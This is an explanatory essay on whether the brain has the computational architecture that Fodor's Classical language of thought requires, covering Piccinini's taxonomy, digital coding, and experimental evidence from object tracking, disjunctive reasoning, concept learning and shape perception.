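# Does the brain contain the computational architecture that the Classical language of thought requires?

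## What the Classical theory claims and what machinery it needs

The language of thought hypothesis (LOT) holds that at least some thinking uses mental representations built like sentences. A mental representation is a state of a mind or brain that carries meaning. On this view, some of these states work as words, which combine into sentences whose meaning depends on the words and their arrangement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a thinker makes a deduction by transforming the mental sentences *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale* into *Moby Dick is a mammal*. Philosophers often call the inner language Mentalese. On the best-known account, it is distinct from English and all other spoken languages, and thinkers cannot observe it by introspection.

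William of Ockham wrote a systematic treatment of mental language in about 1323, but the modern debate dates from Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). In the reconstruction given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued that the only remotely plausible models of cognition were computational, that computation presupposes a language-like medium of representation, and that psychologists were therefore provisionally committed to an inner language.

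Fodor modelled thinking on the digital computer. In the version of his theory that philosophers now call Classical LOT, thinking is the processing of digitally encoded, sentence-like symbols. This is a claim about brains as well as minds, because a computer that manipulates symbols has parts that encode, store and transform them. If people think in the same way, their brains must have parts that do the same work. Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that neuroscience has already ruled this out. Defenders of the Classical view reply that a network of neurons could realise a Classical system, so we can learn little about whether the brain is one from how its neurons look. Judging between them requires knowing what the theory needs a brain to contain, and its adherents have not always agreed about that.

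### Structured representations and the processes that use them

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the standard statement of the Classical view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which defended it against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple interconnected units. They define Classical models by two claims. The first is that mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are simple, others have simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure. For example, a process that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into P will turn "A and B" into "A", and "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)", whatever the letters mean.

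A constituent is a part of a complex representation that has a meaning of its own. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, *the candidate from Trenton* is a constituent of the thought *the candidate from Trenton has a toupee*, but *Trenton has* is not. Constituents also fill roles. In *Abdel drove Louise*, Abdel fills the role of the driver and Louise the role of the one driven. In *Louise drove Abdel*, the same two fillers swap roles. A language-like system keeps a filler the same whichever role it occupies, which is why both thoughts are about the same two people.

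Fodor and Pylyshyn use two toy machines to explain how the Classical theory differs from connectionism. The connectionist machine has one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", with a link between them, so that exciting the first node excites the second. The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. Both machines get from "A&B" to "A". But the expression on the tape contains an "A" as a literal part, whereas the node has no meaningful parts. Only its label does, and the label is there for the human reader. Changing the symbols on the tape would therefore change what the Classical machine does, while relabelling the nodes would have no effect on how the connectionist machine runs.

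They mean this physically. Symbol structures, they write, "correspond to real physical structures in the brain", and the relations among the parts of an expression correspond to physical relations among brain states. A footnote spells out the mapping. Let F assign a physical state to each expression, beginning with the simple symbols. For complex expressions there must then be some physical relation R such that

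F[P & Q] = R(F[P], F[Q])

for any P and Q whatever. For "(A&B)&C" the rule applies twice, once to join A with B and once to join the result with C, and the physical relation has to be the same, or do the same job, both times. It is not enough to find one brain state for "A", another for "B" and an unrelated third for "A&B". The physical structure must also cause the behaviour. A brain whose states happened to line up with sentences, while some mechanism unresponsive to their structure drove what it did, would not be Classical.

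Critics sometimes overlook how much the definition leaves open. A Classical system does not need a central executive or an explicit representation of the rules it follows, and it may run operations one at a time or in parallel. Evidence that brains work in parallel, or have no central processor, therefore does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Six versions and their hardware

Piccinini separates several hypotheses called "language of thought" (LOT). Representational LOT is only the claim that some cognitive states represent things in a language-like way. Such representations need at least parts that act as subjects and predicates, combinations of these that act as simple sentences, and combinations of simple sentences into complex ones. Computational LOT adds that some form of computation processes these representations. It is Classical if the representations and computations are digital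 and Nonclassical if they are nondigital. Piccinini then divides Classical LOT into three strengths, according to how much of a computer's design each attributes to the brain.

| Version | Distinctive claim | What a brain must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Representational LOT | Some cognitive states represent in a language-like way | Neural representations with language-like structure; no particular architecture |
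| Computational LOT | Computation of some kind processes them | Components that combine and transform such representations in keeping with their meaning |
| Nonclassical LOT | The code and the computation are nondigital | Nondigital neural codes and circuits that can carry language-like structure |
| Weak Classical LOT | Digital computing systems carry out cognition | Components whose states encode words, sentences and the order of their parts as digits, and which operate on those digits |
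| Moderate Classical LOT | Special-purpose processors are distinct from memory | All that weak Classical LOT needs, plus a lasting digital memory and control components that track locations and schedule operations |
| Strong Classical LOT | Stored programs control the processors | Digital memory that holds instructions as well as data, and processors that execute those instructions |

The three Classical versions correspond to ways of building a flexible digital machine. A hardwired circuit performs a fixed operation, and changing the operation means changing the wiring. Operators of some early computers did this by moving cables, but brains switch between tasks without an operator. Piccinini describes two ways a Classical theorist could explain this. The circuits may be plastic, reorganising themselves over time, which suits the weak and moderate versions. Or the brain may keep its programs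 in memory and run whichever one the task requires, which is the strong version. Strong Classical LOT requires more machinery in total but less fixed control wiring than the moderate version, because stored instructions take over much of the control.

Piccinini places Fodor's 1975 book in the strong camp and some of Fodor's other work in the moderate one. The 1988 definition requires much less. It doesn't require a memory separate from the processors, let alone stored programs. If the brain had no stored programs, that would refute the 1975 theory, as Piccinini reads it, but would not affect the 1988 definition.

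The hypotheses differ in scope as well as strength. They may cover all cognition or only a little of it, and may include insects or only people. Many defenders, including Fodor, allow that the mind also uses images and other formats. So failing to find sentence-like codes in a visual area, for example, would not by itself refute the general hypothesis.

### Digits, symbols and categories

Piccinini's distinction between Classical and Nonclassical LOT depends entirely on the notion of a digit. A digit is a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types. The system can reliably distinguish these types and can string digits together in a definite order from first to last. Digits do not come in degrees. In an ordinary computer chip, a range of low voltages all count as 0 and a range of high voltages all count as 1, and small differences within either range do not affect the computation.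 A quantity is graded when such small differences can affect the computation.

"Symbol" causes more trouble, because writers on LOT use it in at least four senses and seldom say which. It can mean any representation. It can also mean a representation whose meaning is arbitrary, like the word "dog" but unlike a drawing of a dog, which is how the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used it. Psychologists may mean an amodal representation, one not tied to a particular sense. In logic and computer science, a symbol is a digitally encoded item. Piccinini argues that Classical LOT needs symbols that are both arbitrary in meaning and digital in form. Hardly anyone doubts that brains have representations, or that people who understand the word "dog" have some arbitrary ones. Amodality is irrelevant, because people can take in language by ear, by eye or, in Braille, by touch, and because a representation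 can be amodal without resembling a sentence. An experiment that finds "symbols" in one of the weaker senses therefore does not show that the brain has the symbols the Classical theory requires.

Discrete categories are also insufficient evidence of digits, because they satisfy only one part of the definition and a Classical theorist has to show the rest. People and animals sort continuous variation into discrete kinds. For example, a perceiver often experiences a sharp jump at some point on a smooth physical spectrum, and an animal walks or runs without passing through every gait in between. But graded machinery can produce a sharp boundary. Piccinini mentions lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, as one way a brain might exaggerate small differences near a boundary. The result is categorical, but the firing that produces it still varies by degrees, and those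 degrees may affect how fast or how confidently the animal responds. Digits must also combine in an order that matters, and discrete categories don't guarantee this. An animal may have one neural state for walking and another for running without any means of combining them into a longer expression whose meaning depends on which comes first.

Language-like structure and digital coding can also occur separately. A computer can digitise a photograph, which isn't structured like a sentence, and Piccinini gives cursive handwriting and pictographs as examples of nondigital encodings of language. The handwriting example seems less clear than he suggests. The pen stroke varies continuously, but a competent reader sorts it into a small set of letters in a definite order, and described that way it looks digital. Whether a code is digital can depend on whether one considers the physical trace or how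 the code's user interprets it, and much of the argument about neurons depends on the same distinction.

### Four levels of description

When a machine multiplies two numbers, multiplication is the computation, or the task it performs. The algorithm is the method, such as working out partial products and then adding them. The computational architecture is the organised set of parts that carry out the method: a processor, a memory, and whatever controls the flow of data between them. The hardware is what those parts consist of, such as microchips. The three-level scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr made famous in 1982 goes straight from algorithm to physical implementation. Piccinini restores architecture as a separate level, which Marr and Tomaso Poggio had included in an earlier paper under the name "mechanisms".

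The extra level matters because it shows how facts about neurons could bear on a theory of thought. Engineers have built the same digital architecture out of electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes and integrated circuits, so the material alone does little to determine the architecture. But a system can run a digital algorithm only if it has components that work as logic gates, the elementary switches that combine digital signals. The same holds for analog computers, which solve equations using continuously varying quantities. An engineer can build an analog integrator from balls rolling on a disc or from electronic amplifiers, but a machine without an integrator is not a general-purpose analog computer. Hardware therefore limits which architectures are possible, and the architecture limits which algorithms can run. Piccinini concludes that if brains lack the parts for a Classical architecture,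 they do not run Classical algorithms, however well those algorithms fit people's behaviour. Defenders can reply that the neurons might jointly realise a Classical virtual machine, a computing system that exists in the organised activity of another one.

The two sides also use "architecture" differently. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean the basic operations and resources that work on representations, like those a user's manual would list. Piccinini would count most of these as part of the algorithm. So their conclusion that the mind's architecture is Classical and his reply that the brain's is not are partly about different levels.

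### One inference, step by step

A machine could store two sentences, "Ann loves Bob" and "whoever loves Bob is kind", and derive "Ann is kind". Its code uses seven digits: 1 for *loves*, 2 for *kind*, 3 for *Ann*, 4 for *Bob*, 5 for *if*, 6 for *then*, and 7 for *x*, a variable that can stand for anyone. The relation comes first, then the lover, then the loved, so "Ann loves Bob" is 1 3 4. "Whoever loves Bob is kind" becomes "if x loves Bob then x is kind", or 5 1 7 4 6 2 7.

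1. Code. The machine needs physical states for the seven digits that it never confuses, and a fixed order for reading them, since 1 4 3 would mean that Bob loves Ann. All three Classical versions require this.
2. Address. The machine keeps 1 3 4 at memory location 20 and the longer sentence at location 30. Moderate and strong Classical LOT need such locations. Weak Classical LOT does not, because the sentences could persist as states of the very circuit that does the reasoning.
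3. Fetch. A control component sends the number 30 to the memory, which returns a copy of the sentence there to the processor. It does the same with 20. Only the moderate and strong versions need this transfer.
4. Comparison. The processor lines up the condition of the general sentence, 1 7 4, with the stored fact, 1 3 4. The first digits match and so do the last. In the middle, the variable 7 meets 3. Had the stored fact been that Ann loves Carl, the last digits would have differed and the inference would have stopped. Every Classical version needs a part that does this.
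5. Substitution. The machine temporarily binds the filler 3 to the variable 7, so that for the length of this inference *x* is Ann. It then copies out the end of the general sentence, 2 7, with 3 in place of 7, and gets 2 3: Ann is kind. This is variable binding, and every Classical version requires it. The same operation would have worked for any lover of Bob.
6. Write. The machine puts 2 3 at an empty location, say 40, where a later inference can find it. The moderate and strong versions need this. In a weak Classical system it is enough for the circuit to settle into a state that encodes 2 3.

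A Classical system also needs a way to carry out the steps in the right order. In a moderate Classical system, the organisation of the control circuitry does this. In a strong one, the memory holds a list of instructions (fetch 30, fetch 20, compare, substitute, write to 40), encoded in digits like everything else, and the processor reads and executes them. A different list would make the same processor do something else. The sentence "whoever loves Bob is kind" is data, a belief about people, rather than part of that program, even though it resembles a rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that the rule of inference that uses this belief may be built into the wiring without being represented anywhere in the machine.

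The comparison in step 4 is the easiest of these operations to overlook and perhaps the most demanding. The philosopher Murat Aydede pointed out in *Language of Thought* (1997) that a processor needs two kinds of information about the symbols it works on: their overall logical form and the identity of their constituents. It cannot apply a general sentence to a particular fact, for example, unless something can establish that the Bob in one is the same type of symbol as the Bob in the other. A brain would therefore have to recognise the same filler when it appears in a different structure, and do so fast enough to be useful.

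### Whether the symbols must be literal parts

In the machine above, the digit for Ann sits inside the string for "Ann loves Bob". Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made this a requirement in 1990, when they held that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does. Such a scheme is usually called concatenative. Aydede argues that concatenation should not be part of the definition of a language of thought. He requires that representations have combinatorial structure and that processes respond to it, and he treats how the structure is physically present as a question of realisation.

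His simplest counterexample is Gödel numbering, a technique from logic that turns every expression into a single number. With the code above, the digits can serve as powers of successive primes. "Ann loves Bob", 1 3 4, becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5⁴, which is 33,750. "Bob loves Ann", 1 4 3, becomes 2¹ × 3⁴ × 5³, which is 20,250. The numeral 20,250 contains no 1, 3 or 4, so the codes for *loves*, *Ann* and *Bob* are not parts of it. Yet a number has only one factorisation into primes, so factorising 20,250 recovers all three constituents and their order.

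Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, devised a scheme for neural networks that does something similar with patterns of activity. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product. It then adds up the results for all the roles. In a small example that leaves out the verb, let Ann be (1, 1) and Bob (1, −1), and let the lover role be (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role (0.8, −0.6). Ann as lover gives a grid with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Bob as loved gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their sum, which stands for the whole sentence, has rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). Neither person's list appears in it, but both can be recovered. To find the lover, one multiplies each row by the lover role, number by number, and adds the results. The first row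 gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, so the answer is (1, 1), which is Ann. The same calculation with the loved role gives (1, −1), which is Bob.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that if the constituents are not present when the whole is, they cannot cause anything, and it would be a miracle if processing were sensitive to them. Aydede answers that the whole pattern has physical properties that depend on its constituents, and that these properties can do the causing. He illustrates this with an experiment by David Chalmers, who used one network to compress 125 active English sentences, built from five names and five verbs, and their passive counterparts into patterns without separate parts. Chalmers then trained a second network to turn 70 of the compressed active sentences into their compressed passives. When tested on the other 55, the network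 converted all of them correctly without unpacking them first.

Aydede does not claim that this settles the matter. The domain was tiny, and he thinks it hard to see how a compressed pattern could keep the identity of every constituent available to processing as expressions grow longer, whereas concatenation guarantees that nothing is lost. He claims only that if such networks can be made to work at scale, they will be new kinds of language of thought rather than rivals to it. This conditional seems right, since neither of Fodor and Pylyshyn's two defining claims mentions concatenation. Their text can be read either way on whether constituents must be physical parts of the expressions that contain them. The tape machine contains its symbols as literal parts, but their general statement is only that the relation "part of" must correspond to some physical relation among brain states.

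### What depends on digitality

Aydede's broad definition differs from Piccinini's Nonclassical LOT. Aydede suggests calling concatenative models Classical and the others Nonclassical, whereas Piccinini separates the two by digital coding. Gödel numerals are digital but not concatenative, so they are classified differently under the two definitions. Aydede also keeps a condition that Piccinini's Nonclassical LOT gives up. He writes that the basic symbol types of any formal system must be disjoint, so that no token belongs to two of them, and that there must be a reliable procedure for telling which type a token belongs to. He says that this amounts, intuitively, to describing a digital system.

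Piccinini regards digital coding as so basic to the Classical view that its defenders usually leave it unstated. Without it, he argues, Classical LOT reduces to the generic computational version. There is decent evidence for this reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes LOT as treating mental representation as digital. Fodor himself, in a 2005 letter to Piccinini, accepted that neural processes appear to be nondigital and concluded that they were not computational: "what is usually characterized as computational neurology isn't computational". But the 1988 definition does not mention digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a minimal form of the hypothesis, with structured mental representations and a compositional semantics, from the further claim that the mind computes in the style of a Turing machine, the idealised symbol-manipulating device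 on which the theory of digital computation rests.

If digitality is essential to Classical LOT, then recordings from neurons can refute the theory by showing that the brain's code is graded at every level. If digitality is optional, a defender could accept the same recordings and still say that the brain realises sentence-like structure in a graded medium, and Piccinini's favoured theory might turn out to be similar to Fodor's. The two would still differ, because Piccinini holds that neural processes rely on many features besides syntactic structure, while Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the processes work on structure. Piccinini's usage has the advantage that neuroscientists could find Classical LOT to be false.

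Both definitions depend on whether variation in neural firing affects later processing. Suppose a group of neurons fires a little differently each time a person thinks of Ann. If everything that receives the signal responds to all those variants in the same way, the group's activity meets Aydede's condition and most of Piccinini's definition of a digit, with only the ordering still to be shown. If the variations change which conclusion the person draws or how the next operation goes, the brain has a category for Ann but no digit for her.

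## What behaviour shows about the format of thought

Most of the evidence for a language of thought comes from psychology, where researchers infer the form of a mental representation from what people and animals do with it, how long they take and what mistakes they make. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) makes the fullest recent case of this kind. They draw on hundreds of experimental results, mostly from areas that seem remote from language, such as vision, animal behaviour and snap judgements. They argue that if sentence-like representations turn up even there, we should expect them in much of the mind. Like Fodor, they accept that minds also use other formats. The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries by other researchers, and *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023) is the three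 authors' reply.

### Six properties and what they could mean

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum characterise a language of thought by six properties.

- Discrete constituents. The representation has separate parts for an individual and for each of its features. One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink" untouched, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch carries both the colour and the shape.
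- Role-filler independence. As in the example of Abdel and Louise, fillers and roles each stay the same when the pairing changes.
- Predicate-argument structure. The representation applies a predicate to something, as in "Mary is tall", and the result is true or false. A single unstructured node that stands for "John smokes" does not count.
- Logical operators. There are separate symbols for *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*, which work in the same way whatever they apply to.
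- Inferential promiscuity. The system can use the representation in inferences automatically, without the help of natural language.
- Abstract content. The representation can stand for a category such as *bottle* without specifying a shape or colour.

The authors say that perhaps none of the six properties is necessary for a language of thought, and that other formats may share some of them. They argue that the properties turn up together. Philosophers of science call such a group a homeostatic property cluster, meaning that something keeps the properties together, so finding some of them makes the others more likely. A system that represents bottles abstractly seems to have no special reason to store colour separately from shape as well, unless it has a language of thought.

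The definitions of the six properties don't mention digits. Piccinini goes further and argues that a format could have all six without being language-like. In his view, four of them (discrete constituents, role-filler independence, inferential promiscuity and abstract content) are common in formats that nobody would call a language. For example, one can assemble a picture from discrete pictograms. He finds the other two ambiguous and distinguishes four possible meanings of each.

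| What the brain would have | Reading of "predicate-argument structure" | Reading of "logical operators" |
|---|---|---|
| No LOT | Binding representations of properties to representations of objects | Performing operations equivalent to *and*, *or* and *not*, as simple neural networks can |
| Nonclassical LOT | Combining representations, possibly graded, that do the work of predicates and subjects | Using representations, possibly graded, that do the work of words like *or* and *all* |
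| Weak or moderate Classical LOT | Combining digitally encoded predicates with digitally encoded arguments | Combining digitally encoded connectives with digitally encoded sentences to draw inferences |
| Strong Classical LOT | Executing digital instructions that have predicate-argument structure | Performing logical operations by executing digital instructions |

The table lists the readings from least to most speculative. An experiment supports a more speculative reading only if the less speculative ones would have predicted a different result.

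### Tracking objects whose features change

An object file is a representation that picks out an individual thing, follows it as it moves and stores information about it in visual working memory. In a typical tracking experiment, participants track a few items moving around a screen among distractors. They can do this while the items change colour or shape, and even after forgetting those features. So the representation of the individual does not depend on the representations of its properties.

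People can also forget one property of an object while remembering another. They may forget an item's colour but remember its orientation, or forget whether a book was open but remember its colour. Sometimes they attach the colour of one object to another, which suggests that the colour representation stays intact when it is reassigned. Object files also store abstract information. In one task, an image appears briefly on each of two objects, the objects move, and a test item then appears on one of them. People respond faster if the test item matches what they saw earlier on the same object. This also happens when the image is a picture of an apple and the test item is the word "apple", but not when the two items are merely associated, like bread and butter.

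Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also look for something like grammar. "That spherical object is red" and "That red object is spherical" mention the same two properties, but the first uses shape to pick out the object and colour to describe it, while the second does the reverse. They find a similar asymmetry in object files. When an object disappears behind a screen, its file stays attached to it only if it reappears at a place that fits its path, but often stays attached even if its colour has changed. Position therefore helps determine which object the file is about, while colour is often just information about that object.

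Piccinini thinks that tracking objects as their features change requires only binding properties to objects, and so no LOT. He does not discuss the separate forgetting, the swaps or the asymmetry, but binding alone can explain them too. A system could have one table for positions, another for colours and a third for orientations, each with a row for every object. If entries fade independently, the system can lose an object's colour and keep its orientation. If two rows of a table get mixed up, two objects will swap features. If the tracking process uses only the table of positions, position alone will determine which object the system follows. This system cannot represent that an object is not red, or join two of its entries with "or".

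The entries also don't need to be digital. In one experiment, people's memories of colours drifted towards the centre of the category. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who cite the experiment, take this to mean that an object file stores a category such as *red* together with a noisy estimate of the particular shade. That estimate looks graded, though the category might be digital.

### Finding a hidden reward

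In the two-cup task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, out of the participant's sight, and then shows that one cup is empty. Participants who go straight to the other cup seem to use a disjunctive syllogism, reasoning that the reward is in A or B, that it is not in A, and that it must therefore be in B. Some individuals of many species pass the test, and so do two-year-old children. But in 2016 the psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that a participant could pass without any notion of "or". The participant might have two unconnected thoughts, *maybe A* and *maybe B*, and drop the first when cup A turns out to be empty.

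Mody and Carey therefore used two pairs of cups and hid one reward in each pair. The experimenter then showed that one cup in the first pair was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. Participants who only rule out the empty cup should treat the other three as equally possible and choose the certain cup a third of the time, whereas those who complete the syllogism should choose it every time.

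In the replications that Carey describes in a commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, children aged two and a half chose the cup that was certain to hold a reward half the time. At the age of three, 80% of children still chose it half the time, and the rest always chose it. Chimpanzees also chose it half the time. Carey suggests that participants imagine the reward in one cup of the second pair and treat that as a fact, so two cups seem equally good. She concludes that the children who chose the certain cup half the time, and probably the chimpanzees, are not reasoning with "or".

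Her explanation does not fit every case. A grey parrot named Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version, outperforming five-year-old children. In another experiment, chimpanzees pulled two ropes when either of two opaque boxes might hold a reward, but only one when the boxes were transparent, so they seemed to have both possibilities in mind at once. In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Alderete and Xu, in which children chose between a gumball machine that might deliver the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to. The machines were transparent, so the children had little to remember, and three-year-olds chose correctly about 90% of the time. The earlier failures may therefore reflect limits of memory more than a lack of logic.

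Researchers disagree most about infants who cannot yet talk. Carey reports that 15-month-olds choose the empty container half the time in the two-cup task, while 17-month-olds pass without training. But by about 17 months, children learning French or Hungarian understand words for "no" and "not". Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) used a less demanding task. Twelve-month-olds saw a snake and a ball go behind a screen, and then saw a cup scoop up one of them without revealing which. When the snake came out, the infants' pupils dilated and their eyes darted to the cup, as adults' did. They later looked longer if the cup held something other than the ball.

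Carey thinks that object files can explain this without any logic. The infant remembers two objects and matches each to what it sees, so once the snake has appeared, only the ball is left to match to what is in the cup. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that adults, who can reason by elimination, show the same eye movements, so Carey would have to say that adults match objects in this way too. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't refute Carey's account, because adults may well use the less demanding method when it is enough.

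Even if infants and parrots do reason by elimination, they may not have a symbol for "or". In his commentary, Cesana-Arlotti describes how a creature could instead keep a separate mental model of each possibility and erase any model that conflicts with what it sees. This method always leads to valid conclusions, but it has no symbol for "or" that could be part of a larger thought such as *not (A or B)*. The parrot's success is evidence against imagining only one possibility at a time, but not against keeping several models in mind together. The cup tasks therefore require only logic-like operations, which on Piccinini's reading do not need a LOT.

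### Learning invented concepts

Some of the most precise evidence comes from computer models that combine a language of thought with probability. In a probabilistic language of thought, a concept is a formula built from a fixed stock of basic symbols, and learning means working out which formula best accounts for the examples so far. The model begins with a preference for short formulas and revises it by Bayes' rule:

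P(formula | examples) ∝ P(examples | formula) × P(formula)

Suppose each symbol in a formula divides the formula's starting probability by 4, and a teacher labels objects correctly nine times in ten. A learner is considering whether "wudsy" means *blue*, which has one symbol, or *blue or green*, which has three. *Blue* starts out 16 times as probable. But whenever the teacher calls a green object a wudsy, that label is nine times as probable if the word means *blue or green*. After one green wudsy, the odds still favour *blue* by 16 to 9. After two, they favour *blue or green* by 81 to 16.

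If the learner's language has no symbol for "or", it can still express the concept as *not (not blue and not green)*. But this formula takes six symbols, so *blue* starts out 1,024 times as probable, and the learner must see four green wudsies instead of two before the longer formula becomes more probable than *blue*. Two languages that can express the same concepts therefore predict different rates of learning, which researchers can compare with how fast people learn.

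In 2016, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught people invented concepts by example, some built from connectives like *and* and *or* and others from quantifiers like *all* and *some*. They then compared how well models with different basic symbols accounted for people's learning. Models that relied only on simple features, on similarity to remembered examples or on a bias towards one response did badly. Models with a single connective that can be used to build all the others did better. Those with a full set of connectives did better still, and adding quantifiers over individuals improved them further. Adding more powerful quantifiers, which also range over properties, did not help, so greater expressive power alone does not explain why the best models did well.

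This is good evidence about which concepts people find easy, but the mechanism could be quite different from the model. A Bayesian model usually specifies what a learner computes, but not how. Many procedures could produce the same learning curve. For example, a neural network's connections could let it learn concepts with "or" quickly without constructing a formula. Chalmers makes this point against Quilty-Dunn and colleagues in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. They agree that a successful model need not have the same form as the mental representations it describes, and say that they cite such models mainly to show that symbolic approaches are not obsolete.

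Piccinini interprets these results, too, as requiring no LOT. That seems right for the learning curves alone, but it may be too cautious about the participants, who could say to themselves "the tallest one that is blue or green". Piccinini himself accepts that brains represent sentences in a language-like way when people speak, listen or talk silently to themselves. So a Nonclassical LOT is a plausible explanation of how at least some participants did the task, though nothing in the data suggests the digits that a Classical LOT requires.

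### Spotting the odd shape out

Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) showed people six quadrilaterals, five of the same shape and one intruder with one corner moved. The corner always moved by the same amount, yet people found the intruder far more easily among squares and rectangles than among irregular shapes. This was true of French adults, French kindergarten children, and adults from the Himba people of Namibia who had no formal schooling and no words for geometric shapes. Baboons learned the task but did not find the intruder more easily among regular shapes, even after extensive training. Neural networks for image recognition matched the baboons' pattern of errors. The humans' pattern was closer to that of a model that encodes each shape as a list of discrete geometric properties, such as right angles and parallel sides.

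Related experiments described shapes in a small programming language for drawing. People took longer to memorise a shape, and to recognise it after a short delay, when it needed a more complex description in that language. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think such fine-grained timing reveals something about the procedure people follow as well as the outcome. Brain recordings also suggest that people compress regular sequences.

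Piccinini sets out five possible explanations of this research, again from the least speculative to the most:

1. The brain compresses regular patterns with ordinary graded codes, and there is no LOT.
2. Acquiring a natural language helps it to build such compressed codes, which is compatible with a Nonclassical LOT.
3. The compressed codes are digital but not especially language-like.
4. They are both digital and language-like, which requires a weak or, more likely, a moderate Classical LOT.
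5. They are digital computer programs, which requires a strong Classical LOT.

We do not need more than ordinary graded compression to explain the results. The model that did best on the intruder task is a list of properties, and shuffling the list does not change what it represents. So the model lacks the roles that a sentence has and, unlike a string of digits, it makes no use of order.

The timing results have a similar weakness. Apart from position and orientation, a square takes one number to specify, a rectangle two, a parallelogram three, and an arbitrary quadrilateral five. A brain that stored these numbers as graded levels of activity, and took advantage of equal sides and angles, would also find squares easier to remember. An experimenter would need to test shapes whose order of difficulty depends on whether the brain uses this code or a drawing program. Results that favoured the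 program would show which regularities the brain exploits, but not whether it encodes them digitally.

Piccinini guesses that humans differ from baboons because practice at school builds a compressed code for regular patterns. The results from Himba adults and kindergarten children suggest that schooling is not the whole explanation. Schooling may still strengthen the ability, since preschoolers and unschooled adults generally perform between monkeys and educated adults in this line of research.

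### Drawing conclusions from sentences

The results highest on the ladder come from experiments in which people read sentences. Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) studied implicit attitudes, the quick positive or negative reactions measured with speeded sorting tasks. Many psychologists had assumed that these attitudes are mere associations. Participants read that a green circle would mean that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy and that a purple pentagon would mean that he was malicious. Then they saw one of the shapes, and their implicit attitudes matched its meaning. If they had only associated the name with the words around it, "trustworthy" and "malicious" should have cancelled out.

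When participants read the conditional sentence but saw no shape afterwards, they formed no attitude. In another version, they saw a shape that the sentence had not mentioned, so no conclusion about Ibbonif followed logically. Most tellingly, participants who made a logical mistake on a separate test question shifted their implicit attitudes in line with that mistake, while those who avoided it did not shift theirs.

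Studies of syllogisms support the same conclusion. People are slower to reject "Penguins fly" when it follows from the premises "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds" than when it does not, even if their only task is to judge whether it is believable. The effect persists when they have to hold other material in memory. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues use this to argue that people are not simply reasoning in inner speech, which would compete for the same memory.

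Piccinini accepts that the evidence from implicit attitudes supports a language of thought, but only a generic one that could be Nonclassical. The results on syllogisms seem to support the same limited conclusion. Both sets of results show that something in the brain is sensitive to the logical structure of a sentence after a person has read it, and a graded code could carry that structure. Because both sets of studies used verbal materials, they provide little evidence about thought in creatures without language.

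### Whether the cluster adds weight

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues could accept much of this and still object that it takes the experiments one at a time, when their case depends on the properties occurring together. Attah and Machery (2023), in *Is evidence of language-like properties evidence of a language-of-thought architecture?*, reply that other formats can have the same properties, sometimes several at once, as the language model BERT does. They also count how many of the six properties appear in each area, and find three in implicit attitudes and four in object files, the most in any area.

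The disagreement is partly about whether the properties are independent evidence. If each property is twice as likely in a system with a LOT as in one without, four independent properties would together multiply the odds in favour of a LOT by 16. But if flexible systems of any kind tend to have all four or none, finding the four together will multiply the odds by only about 2. Some of the properties are also connected by definition. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually understand predicate-argument structure as requiring both discrete constituents and role-filler independence, so finding all three in object files does not give them three separate pieces of evidence.

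In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues stress that the results could have contradicted their view. Researchers once thought that visual memory stored an object's features as a single unit. If it did, people would forget an object's features together, and the LOT account of object files would have no support. They ask critics to specify, for each case, another format that lacks many of the six properties and explains the data. The request is reasonable, but it makes alternatives harder to find than they should be. The tables of features described above are not sentences, but they would score well on two of the six properties because they have separate entries and can attach the same colour to different objects.

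The philosophers Adina Roskies and Colin Allen object that the six properties are so loose as to be almost empty, and that even feature maps would qualify. In an influential theory of attention, each feature map records where a single feature, such as a colour, occurs in the visual field. The reply to this objection succeeds, because feature maps have no separate part that stands for an object and no predicate that applies to one, and they represent particular colours and shapes rather than abstract categories. Object files form later, after the visual system has combined the features, and their features are still separable. The six properties therefore exclude some representations, though not graded codes.

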